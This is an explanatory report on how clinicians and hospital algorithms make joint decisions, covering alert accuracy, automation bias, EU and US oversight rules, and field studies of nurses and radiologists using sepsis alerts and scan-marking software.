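# How clinicians and algorithms make decisions together in hospitals: the field evidence

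## Hospital algorithms and the clinician who is meant to check them

A hospital algorithm is software that turns patient data into a score, a mark, an alert or advice. Some are simple sums that doctors wrote, with points for a fast pulse or low blood pressure. Others are AI systems that developers trained on the records or scans of earlier patients, without anyone writing out the rules. The output usually goes to a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional), who decides what to do with it. Whoever signs for the decision, it is a joint one because it depends on both the clinician's judgment and the algorithm's output.

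Hospitals and regulators generally expect the clinician to notice when the algorithm is wrong. How hard that is depends a good deal on the kind of output the algorithm produces.

### Three points of contact

In radiology, software draws a box or outline around any area of a scan, such as a mammogram, that resembles disease, often with a score for how suspicious it looks. The radiologist sees the same image and can check each marked area directly. Disease that the software misses is harder to catch because no mark draws attention to it.

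An early-warning system on a ward scans patient records and raises an alert when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. The most studied alerts are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse who receives an alert may be busy with someone else, and the data behind it may be spread across several screens. Some alerts also come with very little explanation. In 2023 the Californian hospital system UC Davis Health introduced BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, says its notifications were vague and flagged a change in vital signs without specifics.

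Written advice is the newest of these outputs. It comes from large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that write replies to requests. A doctor can describe a case and ask for possible diagnoses, or submit a treatment plan for comment. ChatEHR, a related tool that Stanford Medicine introduced in 2025, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. One physician there said it found hard-to-find information in a cancer patient's file that helped a team including six pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) reach a definitive diagnosis. ChatEHR searches more than it advises, but checking its output poses a similar problem. Fluent text can mix correct and incorrect statements, and a reader can't tell from the text alone that a fact is missing.

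### One alert, from data entry to the bedside

In an emergency department that uses a sepsis alert, for example, a nurse measures blood pressure, temperature and heart rate and enters them in the electronic record, and the laboratory adds blood results later. The software combines the latest values into a score that estimates the patient's risk. A mistyped reading distorts the score, and a late entry delays it.

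The record system displays a flag only when the score passes a threshold, which the vendor or the hospital has set beforehand. A local protocol then determines who must respond and how. Setting the threshold is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more sick patients but also flags more people who do not have the condition.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about a sepsis alert for an elderly woman who had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the patient's vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the standard fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician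 who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one nurse's recollection, and the hospital declined to discuss the case, so it does not show how often such things happen. It does show how many people can be involved in responding to an alert. The charge nurse acted on the flag, the treatment came from the protocol, Hart objected, and it took a physician to change the order.

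### How often an alert is right

Three measures describe an algorithm's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the algorithm flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it matters most to a nurse responding to an alert.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and that the system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

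| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system flags 40 of the 50 sick patients. It also flags 10% of the 950 others, which makes 95 false alerts. The positive predictive value is 40 divided by 135, or about 30%. Most alerts are false despite the system's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because patients without the condition outnumber the sick by 19 to 1.

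The positive predictive value therefore depends on how common the condition is among the patients. If only 10 in 1,000 have it, the same system produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the value falls to about 7%. A figure from an intensive care unit, where many patients are very ill, may not hold on an ordinary ward.

The table also shows two different checking jobs for the clinician. One is to sort the 135 alerts into 40 true and 95 false ones. The other is to find the ten sick patients among the 865 who had no alert.

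### Override, automation bias and the human in the loop

An override is a clinician's decision to go against the algorithm's output. A high override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which alerts were right. In the example, a perfect clinician would override 95 of 135 alerts, about 70%. A careless one who dismissed alerts at random might override just as many.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It includes acting on a false alert and assuming that nothing is wrong because there was no alert. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also describes the opposite error, in which people override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Telling clinicians to "be more sceptical" would reduce automation bias but probably lead them to override accurate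 outputs more often.

Having a human in the loop means that a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. Individual-centred oversight is narrower because it relies on one identified person, usually the treating clinician, to notice and correct the algorithm's errors. According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over his or her own actions, and the right intentions. Hart had the knowledge because he had examined the patient. His power was more limited, since he could withhold the fluids but the new treatment came from the physician.

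### What the law expects of the overseer

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The duties described here do not apply to software outside the high-risk class.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (typically the manufacturer) to design a system that people can effectively oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the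 output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Article 26 concerns the deployer, here the hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

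Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to be a single person or the treating clinician, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. Assigning oversight to an individual is therefore one way a hospital can choose to comply. Article 14 requires confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, not for medicine.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I of the Act. According to the European Union's recitals, those laws include the two medical device regulations. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III.

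Two provisions could narrow the duties further. First, a system already on the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter to public hospitals. Second, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that may limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. These rules cannot limit Article 26. In the meantime, providers and deployers have a lighter duty to support their staff's AI literacy. Under the amended wording, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

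US law treats the clinician's check as a test of whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January 2026 and re-issued on 29 January. A 2016 statute exempts some decision support software from the definition of a device. One condition, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, without relying primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient. Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images from the exemption, so a program that marks scans remains a device.

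A nurse who has only minutes to act on a ward alert may have no real chance to review it. The FDA now considers this time pressure as part of the independent-review condition. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says that software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition, but that the agency has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider the level of automation. Software that fails the condition can still reach hospitals, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The exemption depends on whether the software makes independent review possible, and it does not require hospitals to ensure that anyone carries out the review.

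### Why a test of the algorithm alone is not enough

Developers can measure sensitivity and specificity without involving a clinician, by running an algorithm on stored cases and comparing its output with the known diagnoses. An invented figure added to the earlier example helps show what such a test leaves out. Without any system, the ward staff would recognise 35 of the 50 sick patients.

If all 35 are among the 40 patients the system flags, the alerts can add five at most. With the same 80% sensitivity, the system could instead flag all 15 patients the staff would have missed and 25 of those they would have found. Staff who act on every true alert and stay as watchful as before will then find all 50. Staff who treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear will miss the ten unflagged patients and find 40. Staff who ignore the alerts will still find 35.

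Real wards differ in how much staff and software detect the same problems. UC Davis Health dropped BioButton after a pilot of about a year. Beebe told Scientific American that this was because nurses were already catching the sickest patients much faster, while the hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Staff can also have information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, points out in the same article that how a patient walks or answers questions often never enters the record. The hope is that human oversight will combine both sources of knowledge into better decisions than either would give alone, but Sterz and colleagues report that critics find little evidence that people can reliably do this.

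Even when an alert is correct, a clinician still has to decide how to treat the patient. Hart's patient may well have had sepsis. If she did, a test on stored records would have counted the alert as a success, even if nobody had noticed her catheter.

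## How researchers observe clinicians and algorithms deciding together

To judge a joint decision, a researcher needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the algorithm's output, what the output was, what the clinician then did, and what the right answer was. Hospital records often contain the output and the action but rarely the clinician's first opinion, and the right answer may never become known. Researchers therefore combine several methods, each of which misses some of this information.

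### Watching and questioning clinicians

Shadowing means following clinicians at work and noting what they do. Someone shadowing Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, would have seen him refuse but might not have learned about the patient's dialysis catheter unless he mentioned it. People may also work more carefully when someone is watching.

Interviews can bring out reasons like Hart's, but they depend on memory and on how people want to appear. In private interviews and during fieldwork for the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst's *What do you mean, we use intuition?* (2025), all the clinicians and nurses stressed how much they relied on intuition in diagnosis. In more public settings, they played it down or denied it, and presented their work as purely analytical. Their private accounts do not show how often their intuition was right.

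In a think-aloud study, clinicians say what they are thinking as they work through a case. Researchers hear doubts and abandoned plans that never appear in the patient's record. But speaking may slow or tidy up the clinicians' reasoning, and some reasoning is hard to put into words. In *Redefining intelligence*, van Voorst (2025) asked clinicians about a skin cancer algorithm, and none could explain how they knew when to disregard it.

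The most direct way to detect whether clinicians change their minds is to ask for their judgment both before and after they see the software's output. Without the first answer, researchers can't distinguish a clinician who agreed with the software all along from one who abandoned a correct opinion. Asking first is artificial for ward alerts, which may reach a nurse who has not yet thought about the patient. It may also change the result. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, note that a second opinion can fail to influence experts who have already formed a judgment. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a group that sees the output with one that doesn't, but this gives only an average difference and does not identify who changed their mind.

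### Tracing what the software did

Field notes seldom contain enough about the algorithm, so a researcher may need several kinds of record, some of which the vendor holds rather than the hospital.

| Record | What a researcher can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Output log | What the software calculated, and when | Whether anyone read it |
| Version history | When the vendor changed the model or the screen | How clinicians responded to the change |
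| Regulatory filing | The intended use, and the tests the manufacturer submitted | How the software performs on this hospital's patients |
| Vendor documents | How the vendor tells customers to use the product | How staff use it |
| Threshold settings | How high a score must be to trigger an alert | Who chose the figure, and why |

Two hospitals can run the same software with different thresholds. Researchers can usually find out who set them only by asking, or by looking for the minutes of the meeting that approved them.

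An output log is most useful if it also covers cases in which the clinician saw no recommendation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes "silent" deployment, in which the software runs in the background and stores the recommendation it would have shown. Researchers can then see how often the decisions clinicians made alone matched it.

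Technical records and fieldwork can each correct the other. Van Voorst learned in an Estonian laboratory that a drug company had funded the algorithm's developer and had asked for certain diseases to be detectable, which no output log would have shown. She also writes that the algorithms she studied adjust over time in response to clinicians' feedback. The methods she lists (interviews, informal conversations, observation and published material such as newspaper clippings) can show that clinicians give feedback, but confirming that the software changed as a result would require a version history.

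Researchers also have to request logs before they are deleted. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would cover a typical period of fieldwork but not a comparison between one year and the next.

### HEALTH-AI: a large hospital ethnography

Ethnography combines long observation of people at work with interviews and documents. Van Voorst leads HEALTH-AI, a large ethnographic project at the University of Amsterdam, which is funded by the European Research Council and will run until 2028. The project will study the moments when people follow or depart from an AI system's advice, according to *For fair algorithms in national healthcare*, its page on the European Commission's research portal, CORDIS. The page calls the evidence that people will correct the AI when necessary "extremely thin".

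In the project's first 30 months, the team went to Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, China, the United Arab Emirates and Estonia, according to CORDIS's *Human collaboration with AI agents in national health governance*. The team classes the countries' governments as democratic, flawed or authoritarian. Van Voorst, two doctoral students, a postdoctoral researcher and a student assistant observed staff in six hospitals for three to six months per location and interviewed about 100 health professionals. Van Voorst also interviewed 30 other people, including developers and the managers who buy the software.

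Stays of that length give researchers time to see routine work and earn some trust. Van Voorst reports that trust grew mainly in informal conversations, and she observed staff in canteens and staff rooms as well as offices. Because the project studies one hospital in each of six countries, the team will find it hard to tell whether a difference comes from national regulation or from the habits of one department.

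The sites covered also differ between papers. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) lists Israel instead of Denmark among the six countries, and draws on roundtables with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers. *Redefining intelligence* uses fieldwork from two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, and also quotes a clinician in Israel. Some of this work overlaps with van Voorst's preliminary study in 2021 and 2022.

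The team found interviewees by snowball recruitment, in which each participant suggests others. This helps in hospitals, where an outsider is unlikely to get in without an introduction. But the people recruited tend to know one another, and the method could easily miss a clinician who avoids the software and has little contact with its supporters. Researchers may also later have to criticise the work of the people who introduced them. Van Voorst discussed this difficulty in AC Health's 2025 talk *Working with clinicians, working with AI*. Even with introductions, access can be limited. In the Estonian laboratory, she was allowed into only one short meeting about the algorithm's results, and otherwise relied on interviews, office visits and conversations over coffee.

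To protect participants, van Voorst changes their names and leaves out details such as the hospital where they work. People are more likely to admit to a mistake or a shortcut when they are anonymous. However, anonymity prevents other researchers from returning to the same ward. If a paper also leaves out the product's name, readers cannot compare the field notes with the product's regulatory filing or find out which version the clinicians used.

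Researchers may also witness an error and have to decide whether to intervene. Van Voorst asks what she should have done if a decision made with an algorithm had harmed a patient. She consulted ethical advisers in every country but gives no general rule. Intervening could protect the patient, but it might end the researcher's access and would change the behaviour under study. An anthropologist may also fail to recognise an error. Van Voorst could not interpret the photograph of a mole that a dermatologist showed her. Fieldwork of this kind can reveal much more about how people reach a decision than about whether it was correct.

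### A theatre audience as a source of data

HEALTH-AI also developed a method that van Voorst calls "Future-in-the-Now". *Performative insights* (van Voorst, 2025) divides it into four steps. Researchers first do ordinary fieldwork, then write a play together with the people they have studied. Those people attend the performance with colleagues, friends or relatives of their choice, while the researchers observe and interview the audience. Afterwards, the researchers analyse the reactions alongside the earlier material.

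The team has staged its play at seven venues, including healthcare congresses. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *AI in the hospital* describes one short version, in which a doctor named Vera has overlooked a patient's tumour after her AI tool failed to detect it. She warns the audience that the same could happen to them.

Van Voorst says that the performances provoked anger, concern and relief, and that people explained or defended the practices on stage to those sitting near them. She argues that researchers rarely hear such reactions in normal fieldwork, which is plausible because Vera's mistake is easier to discuss than one's own. But the audience is responding to a script, so its reactions cannot show how often such errors happen. Talking among colleagues is also fairly public, and van Voorst's work on intuition suggests that clinicians adjust what they say in public. She acknowledges a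 problem with consent too, because researchers may overhear people who came only to watch a play.

### Hospital rounds followed by thinking aloud

Sivaraman and colleagues combined two methods to study treatment decisions for sepsis in intensive care. They began with contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people do their normal work and ask questions when they can. Two researchers joined six care teams on morning rounds at four hospitals in one academic system. The teams usually had four to ten members and reviewed five to ten patients in about two hours. After rounds, the researchers interviewed one or more clinicians from the team, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, about the hardest cases of the day and the help they might want from AI. The researchers had not yet shown anyone the software built for the study.

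On these visits, the researchers learned that the clinicians most wanted help with complex patients and that their practice varied widely even within the same hospital system. The researchers therefore chose four difficult cases from real patient records and built seven AI screens to go with them. One screen recommended a treatment, while others gave a risk score, pointed out unusual features of the case or showed what clinicians had done for similar patients. Sivaraman and colleagues call these pieces of information "reasoning cues" and tested eight types.

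Twenty-five fellows (qualified physicians in specialist training) then worked through the four cases over Zoom, explaining their thoughts as if trainees were shadowing them. Each fellow had an AI screen for three of the four cases. In the transcripts, the researchers marked every hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, along with the cue the physician had seen and any clear influence it had. At least two people coded each transcript. The team identified eleven patterns of influence from 544 coded items.

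Sivaraman and colleagues found that an AI screen could prompt a physician to consider a plan by mentioning it, whatever other information it showed about the plan. For a patient given the name Richard, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 physicians who saw a screen, twelve considered starting diuretics and nine of those chose them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered the drugs. One physician said that they "wouldn't necessarily have thought about" diuretics. Counting only how often physicians accepted recommendations would miss this effect when a screen mentioned an option without recommending it.

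The study recorded only five or six decisions for each combination of case and screen, and nobody knows whether diuretics were the better choice for Richard. The researchers also never watched anyone use the new screens to treat a patient. The rounds they observed involved real patients but no reasoning cues, and the physicians who used the cues did so over Zoom, on stored cases, without a team or a patient waiting.

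### Why an override rate does not measure oversight

An override rate can be a misleading measure of how well clinicians check an algorithm, though it is appealing because hospitals can calculate it from their own records. Suppose that a clinician and an algorithm each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer.

| | Cases | Clinician right | Algorithm right |
|---|---|---|---|
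| Both give the right answer | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Both give the wrong answer | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| They disagree, and the algorithm is right | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| They disagree, and the clinician is right | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 850 |

Dr A now sees the algorithm's answers and can switch to them. Dr A does so in 60% of the 250 disagreements, regardless of who is right. This corrects 90 of the 150 cases in which the algorithm was right, and leaves the correct answer in place in 40 of the 100 cases in which Dr A was right. Adding the 700 cases that both got right, Dr A ends with 830 correct answers, which is more than Dr A alone but fewer than the algorithm alone.

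Dr B switches in 80% of the cases where the algorithm is right and in only 20% of those where it is wrong. Dr B therefore corrects 120 wrong answers and keeps 80 right ones, which brings the total to 900 correct answers. Dr B's overall switching rate is 56%, almost the same as Dr A's. If the hospital records only the algorithm's outputs and the final decisions, Dr A will appear to follow the algorithm in 900 cases out of 1,000 and Dr B in 890. Nobody could tell from those two figures that Dr B had 70 more correct answers.

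An override rate alone does not measure oversight, because clinicians with identical rates can differ even more in accuracy. A clinician who switches in 56% of disagreements changes 140 answers, and the final number of correct answers could be anywhere from 740 to 940, depending on which 140 they change.

Reviewing every disagreement would help, but it would miss the 50 errors that clinician and algorithm shared, including Vera's tumour. To find those errors, someone has to take a sample of cases in which the two agreed and check them against other evidence, such as a later scan or a biopsy.

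### When the right answer is a clinician's judgment

The example assumes that someone knows the right answer in all 1,000 cases, but in hospital data the "right answer" is often a record of what other clinicians thought. Sivaraman and colleagues used the records of 30,398 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis, half of them to train their model. They counted sepsis as suspected if a patient received antibiotics and had samples taken for culture within 24 hours of each other. Clinicians order both because they suspect an infection, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected would not be in the data. One of the study's risk scores estimated whether a patient would later receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used this as a stand-in for severity, but clinicians also decide who receives vasopressors.

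An algorithm trained on such records learns partly to predict what clinicians do, so its agreement with a clinician is weak evidence that either is right.

Researchers can ask a panel of experts to decide the correct answers, which helps if the panel has better information than the clinician had. If the panel makes the same mistakes, those mistakes are counted as correct answers. Suppose the experts in the 1,000-case example also make the 50 errors that the clinician and algorithm share. The clinician's measured score rises from 800 to 850 and the algorithm's from 850 to 900, and the study reports no shared errors.

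Treatment decisions are even harder to judge as right or wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that guidelines leave considerable uncertainty about how to give fluids, vasopressors and diuretics in sepsis. Some choices lead to better survival on average, but a clinician may be unable to tell at the time which one will suit a particular patient.

### When treatment changes the predicted outcome

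An algorithm that predicts an event also gives staff a reason to prevent it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a judge who sees a score for the risk that a defendant will offend before trial. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have offended if released.

The same thing happens on a ward. Suppose the 40 true alerts out of 135 in the earlier example are for patients who would deteriorate without extra care. If staff respond quickly and prevent ten of those deteriorations, only 30 alerts will be recorded as correct. The system will then look less accurate because staff used it well, with its positive predictive value falling from about 30% to 22%.

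An analyst can also mistakenly count an alert as correct when the treatment itself made the patient sicker. If Hart had given the standard fluids and they had entered his patient's lungs, she would have become sicker, and an analyst checking a deterioration alert against her records might have counted it as correct.

Silent deployment removes part of the problem, because staff cannot respond to an alert they never see. But they still treat patients for other reasons, and that treatment will prevent some of the predicted events. A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when their clinicians see the output, without having to establish which individual alerts were right.

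Wang and Baiocchi treat the algorithm as affecting patients only through the clinician's decision. Accurate advice can therefore fail to help because it is presented in a form clinicians cannot use. A trial that measures only patient outcomes may then find no benefit, but it cannot show that this was the reason.

### When clinicians change with use

Clinicians may respond differently to an algorithm's hundredth output than to its first. Raji and Liu describe three ways this could happen. People may follow an algorithm more as they see it more often. They may follow it less when there are more "high risk" outputs than they can deal with, or after they have seen it make mistakes. Researchers influence all three effects when they choose how many cases will show the output, where to set the threshold and which model to test.

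In trials that randomise by case, the same clinician sees the algorithm's output for some patients and not for others. These trials can misestimate the effect of showing the output for every patient if how often clinicians follow it depends on how often they see it. Suppose that following the algorithm every time would raise the share of patients who receive a drug by 25 percentage points. Clinicians with no recent exposure follow it in 40% of disagreements, and those who see it in every case follow it in 80%. In a trial that shows the output for half of the patients, clinicians come to follow it in about 60% of disagreements. The trial then finds an increase of 15 points (60% of 25), while using the algorithm for every patient would produce an increase of 20. If frequent high-risk outputs instead overwhelm clinicians and they follow the algorithm less often, the trial would overstate the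 effect.

Raji and Liu ran simulations based on a Wisconsin experiment in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. Changing how the simulated judges encountered the score altered its estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but made little difference for white men. Because the data come from a court and Raji and Liu built the judges' behaviour into the simulations, the simulations show how large the error in the estimate might become but little about how hospital clinicians behave.

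Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring four effects. In an invented example, clinicians are deciding their 50th case. Those who have never had the algorithm are right 80% of the time, and those who see it for the first time on this case are right 86% of the time. Clinicians who have had it throughout are right 83% of the time, and those who had it for 49 cases and have just lost it are right 77% of the time.

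| Effect | Comparison at the 50th case | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Algorithm throughout, compared with never | 83 − 80 = +3 |
| Immediate (δ) | Algorithm for the first time, compared with never | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Algorithm throughout, compared with the first time | 83 − 86 = −3 |
| Skilling (λ) | Algorithm just removed, compared with never | 77 − 80 = −3 |

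The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). A trial that compared only "throughout" with "never" would show a gain of three points, but not that half of the initial benefit had gone. The negative skilling effect would suggest that clinicians had become worse at working alone. Researchers could not tell from these figures why the benefit faded. Clinicians might have started to accept or ignore all of the algorithm's output, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which.

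They propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some clinicians to have the algorithm throughout and others never to have it. The remaining clinicians either gain or lose access partway through, at staggered times. With five decisions per clinician, there are ten possible schedules, so the trial needs at least ten clinicians.

In practice it would need many more. Wang and Baiocchi compared this design with randomising by case in a simulation where clinicians increasingly agreed with the algorithm. Randomising by case biases the estimate of the global effect, and in a long trial the bias approaches −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β. Here p is the share of cases that show the output, μ is the algorithm's accuracy, and β is the rise in the probability of agreement from constant exposure. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.85 and β is 0.2, the trial understates the global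 effect by seven percentage points. The estimate is too low because agreeing more often with an algorithm that is right 85% of the time makes decisions more accurate on average, even when the clinician agrees without thinking.

The double wedge removes this bias, but its estimates vary more by chance. It became the more accurate design only with about 175 or more clinicians when β was 0.2, and with almost 3,700 when β was 0.05, which is far more than a trial in one department could include.

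The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, so an update from the vendor could distort the results. The design does not cover large language models, because their replies depend on how each user phrases a request. Finally, it assumes that clinicians do not influence one another, which is doubtful on a ward where a charge nurse can tell a colleague to act on an alert. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that researchers may then have to randomise whole groups or hospitals.

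## Field observation of doctors reading an algorithm's result

Radiology is a convenient place to observe joint decisions because the doctor studies the scan, calls up the software's result and signs the report at one desk. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another diagnosed breast cancer, and the third assessed bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses (some made without AI) and held 33 interviews.

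The radiologists were also teaching students and junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers heard much of what a think-aloud study would provide, but with real patients and ordinary time pressure.

All three departments used similar AI tools. Each tool relied on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from many examples, and performed nearly as well as radiologists in published tests. None showed how it reached its results. Radiologists in all three departments were positive about AI, and senior and junior doctors used it in much the same way. Yet only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of it.

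### A lung scan, from first look to final report

A CT scan of the chest is a stack of cross-sectional images. The radiologist searches it for nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. The scan can also show hundreds of other white circles that are normal tissue or bone. At Urbanside, radiologists scrolled quickly through slices five millimetres thick, then more slowly through one-millimetre slices. A spot that continued from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly was more likely a nodule. Changing the contrast helped with doubtful spots.

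The radiologist then measured each nodule and looked for it on older scans to judge how likely it was to be cancer. Dr J found a three-millimetre nodule that had been the same size five years earlier, and was satisfied that it was benign.

In line with regulatory guidelines, the radiologist made this first judgment before clicking on an icon to see the software's result. The software circled suspected nodules on the scan. If the circles matched the radiologist's own findings, the report was soon finished, but in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, they did not. The software regularly left out a nodule that the radiologist had found, and even more often it marked a spot that the radiologist had not.

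The radiologist then went back to the scan, zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the slices around it, adjusted the contrast and checked older images. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologist could not question the software and used its mark as a reason to look at the scan again.

Dr T had finished his own search when the software marked three places he had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr F checked two unexpected marks and recognised both as normal bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call it "engaged augmentation" when doctors relate the software's result to their own judgment and are willing to change that judgment. Dr F was as engaged as Dr T by this definition, even though he rejected both marks.

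The lung radiologists came to depend on this second look. When a technical fault stopped the results from loading, Dr V messaged a technician, telephoned, and began another case while she waited. Eventually she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the software.

The doctors were also reassured when the software marked nothing. Dr W said that if she saw no nodules and the software marked none, she felt "very comfortable" reporting that there were none. That reassurance is misplaced if both miss the same nodules, such as those hidden behind ribs.

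The lung department was a success in how carefully its doctors used the software, but nobody followed Dr T's patient to find out whether the two extra nodules mattered. One of the radiologists pointed out that almost everyone has nodules, and finding more of them can mean more follow-up scans for healthy people. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that doctors who routinely change their judgment to match the software's may reproduce its errors. They describe frequency mostly in words such as "regularly", so a hospital can't learn from the study what share of lung diagnoses the software changed.

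### Why the breast and bone-age radiologists kept their first answer

The breast radiologists also formed a judgment, then clicked to see the algorithm's result, which usually differed from theirs. They glanced at the marked area and moved on. "I blow so many things off," said Dr G, who complained that the software picked up normal scarring and other harmless tissue.

Each doctor read more than 100 patients' images on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each patient. One extra minute per patient would have added over an hour and a half to the day. The software's marks could give the doctors more to check, but the software had little chance of saving them time. Dr I explained that if an area worried her, she could not skip a biopsy just because the software had not marked it.

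In the bone-age department, the task was simpler. The radiologist compared an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that shows a standard image for each year of age, and chose the closest match. The software gave its answer in years and months, such as "6 years 4 months", which puzzled radiologists who thought in whole years. Dr D estimated one boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the software estimated nearly ten. She compared the X-ray with the textbook images again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

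| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in many thin slices | Eight mammogram images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
| Hardest part without AI | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality is malignant | Radiologists found the task straightforward |
| AI result | Circles on the scan | Symbols on the mammogram | An age, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
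| Usual response to a disagreement | Examined the area again and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same images again and kept the first estimate |

In published tests, the bone-age software had matched radiologists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time. At Urbanside, its age estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right because two estimates a year apart may fall within the same normal range. But a manager who had read only the first figure would not have expected so much disagreement.

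The bone-age department also did less to protect the doctor's first opinion from the software's influence. When a radiologist opened a case, the software's estimate was already in the draft report on a side monitor. Lebovitz and colleagues say that radiologists still formed their own opinions first, but they had to choose not to look at the estimate.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast and bone-age departments as "unengaged", and say that such doctors mostly accept or ignore the software's results blindly. In nearly all the cases they describe, the doctors ignored the results. Dr D kept her own estimate, and the breast radiologists dismissed marks on tissue they had already judged normal. The study is therefore better evidence of doctors disregarding an algorithm than of automation bias. These cases also make it hard to accept the paper's further claim that unengaged use is essentially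 automation. That would be true of a doctor who copied every result into the report, but a doctor who ignores the result works much as she would without the software.

Ignoring a mark is not always careless, either. Dr Z dismissed one because she had already seen the same mass on images from a couple of years before. She had used older images, as a lung radiologist would, but before the mark appeared. An observer who sees a doctor dismiss a result in seconds may miss the earlier work behind that decision.

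### What made the lung department different

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to investigate a result if the tool reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if their other equipment gives them more to examine. The lung radiologists could scroll through a three-dimensional scan and adjust its contrast. The bone-age radiologists had a single flat image and learned little more by looking at it again.

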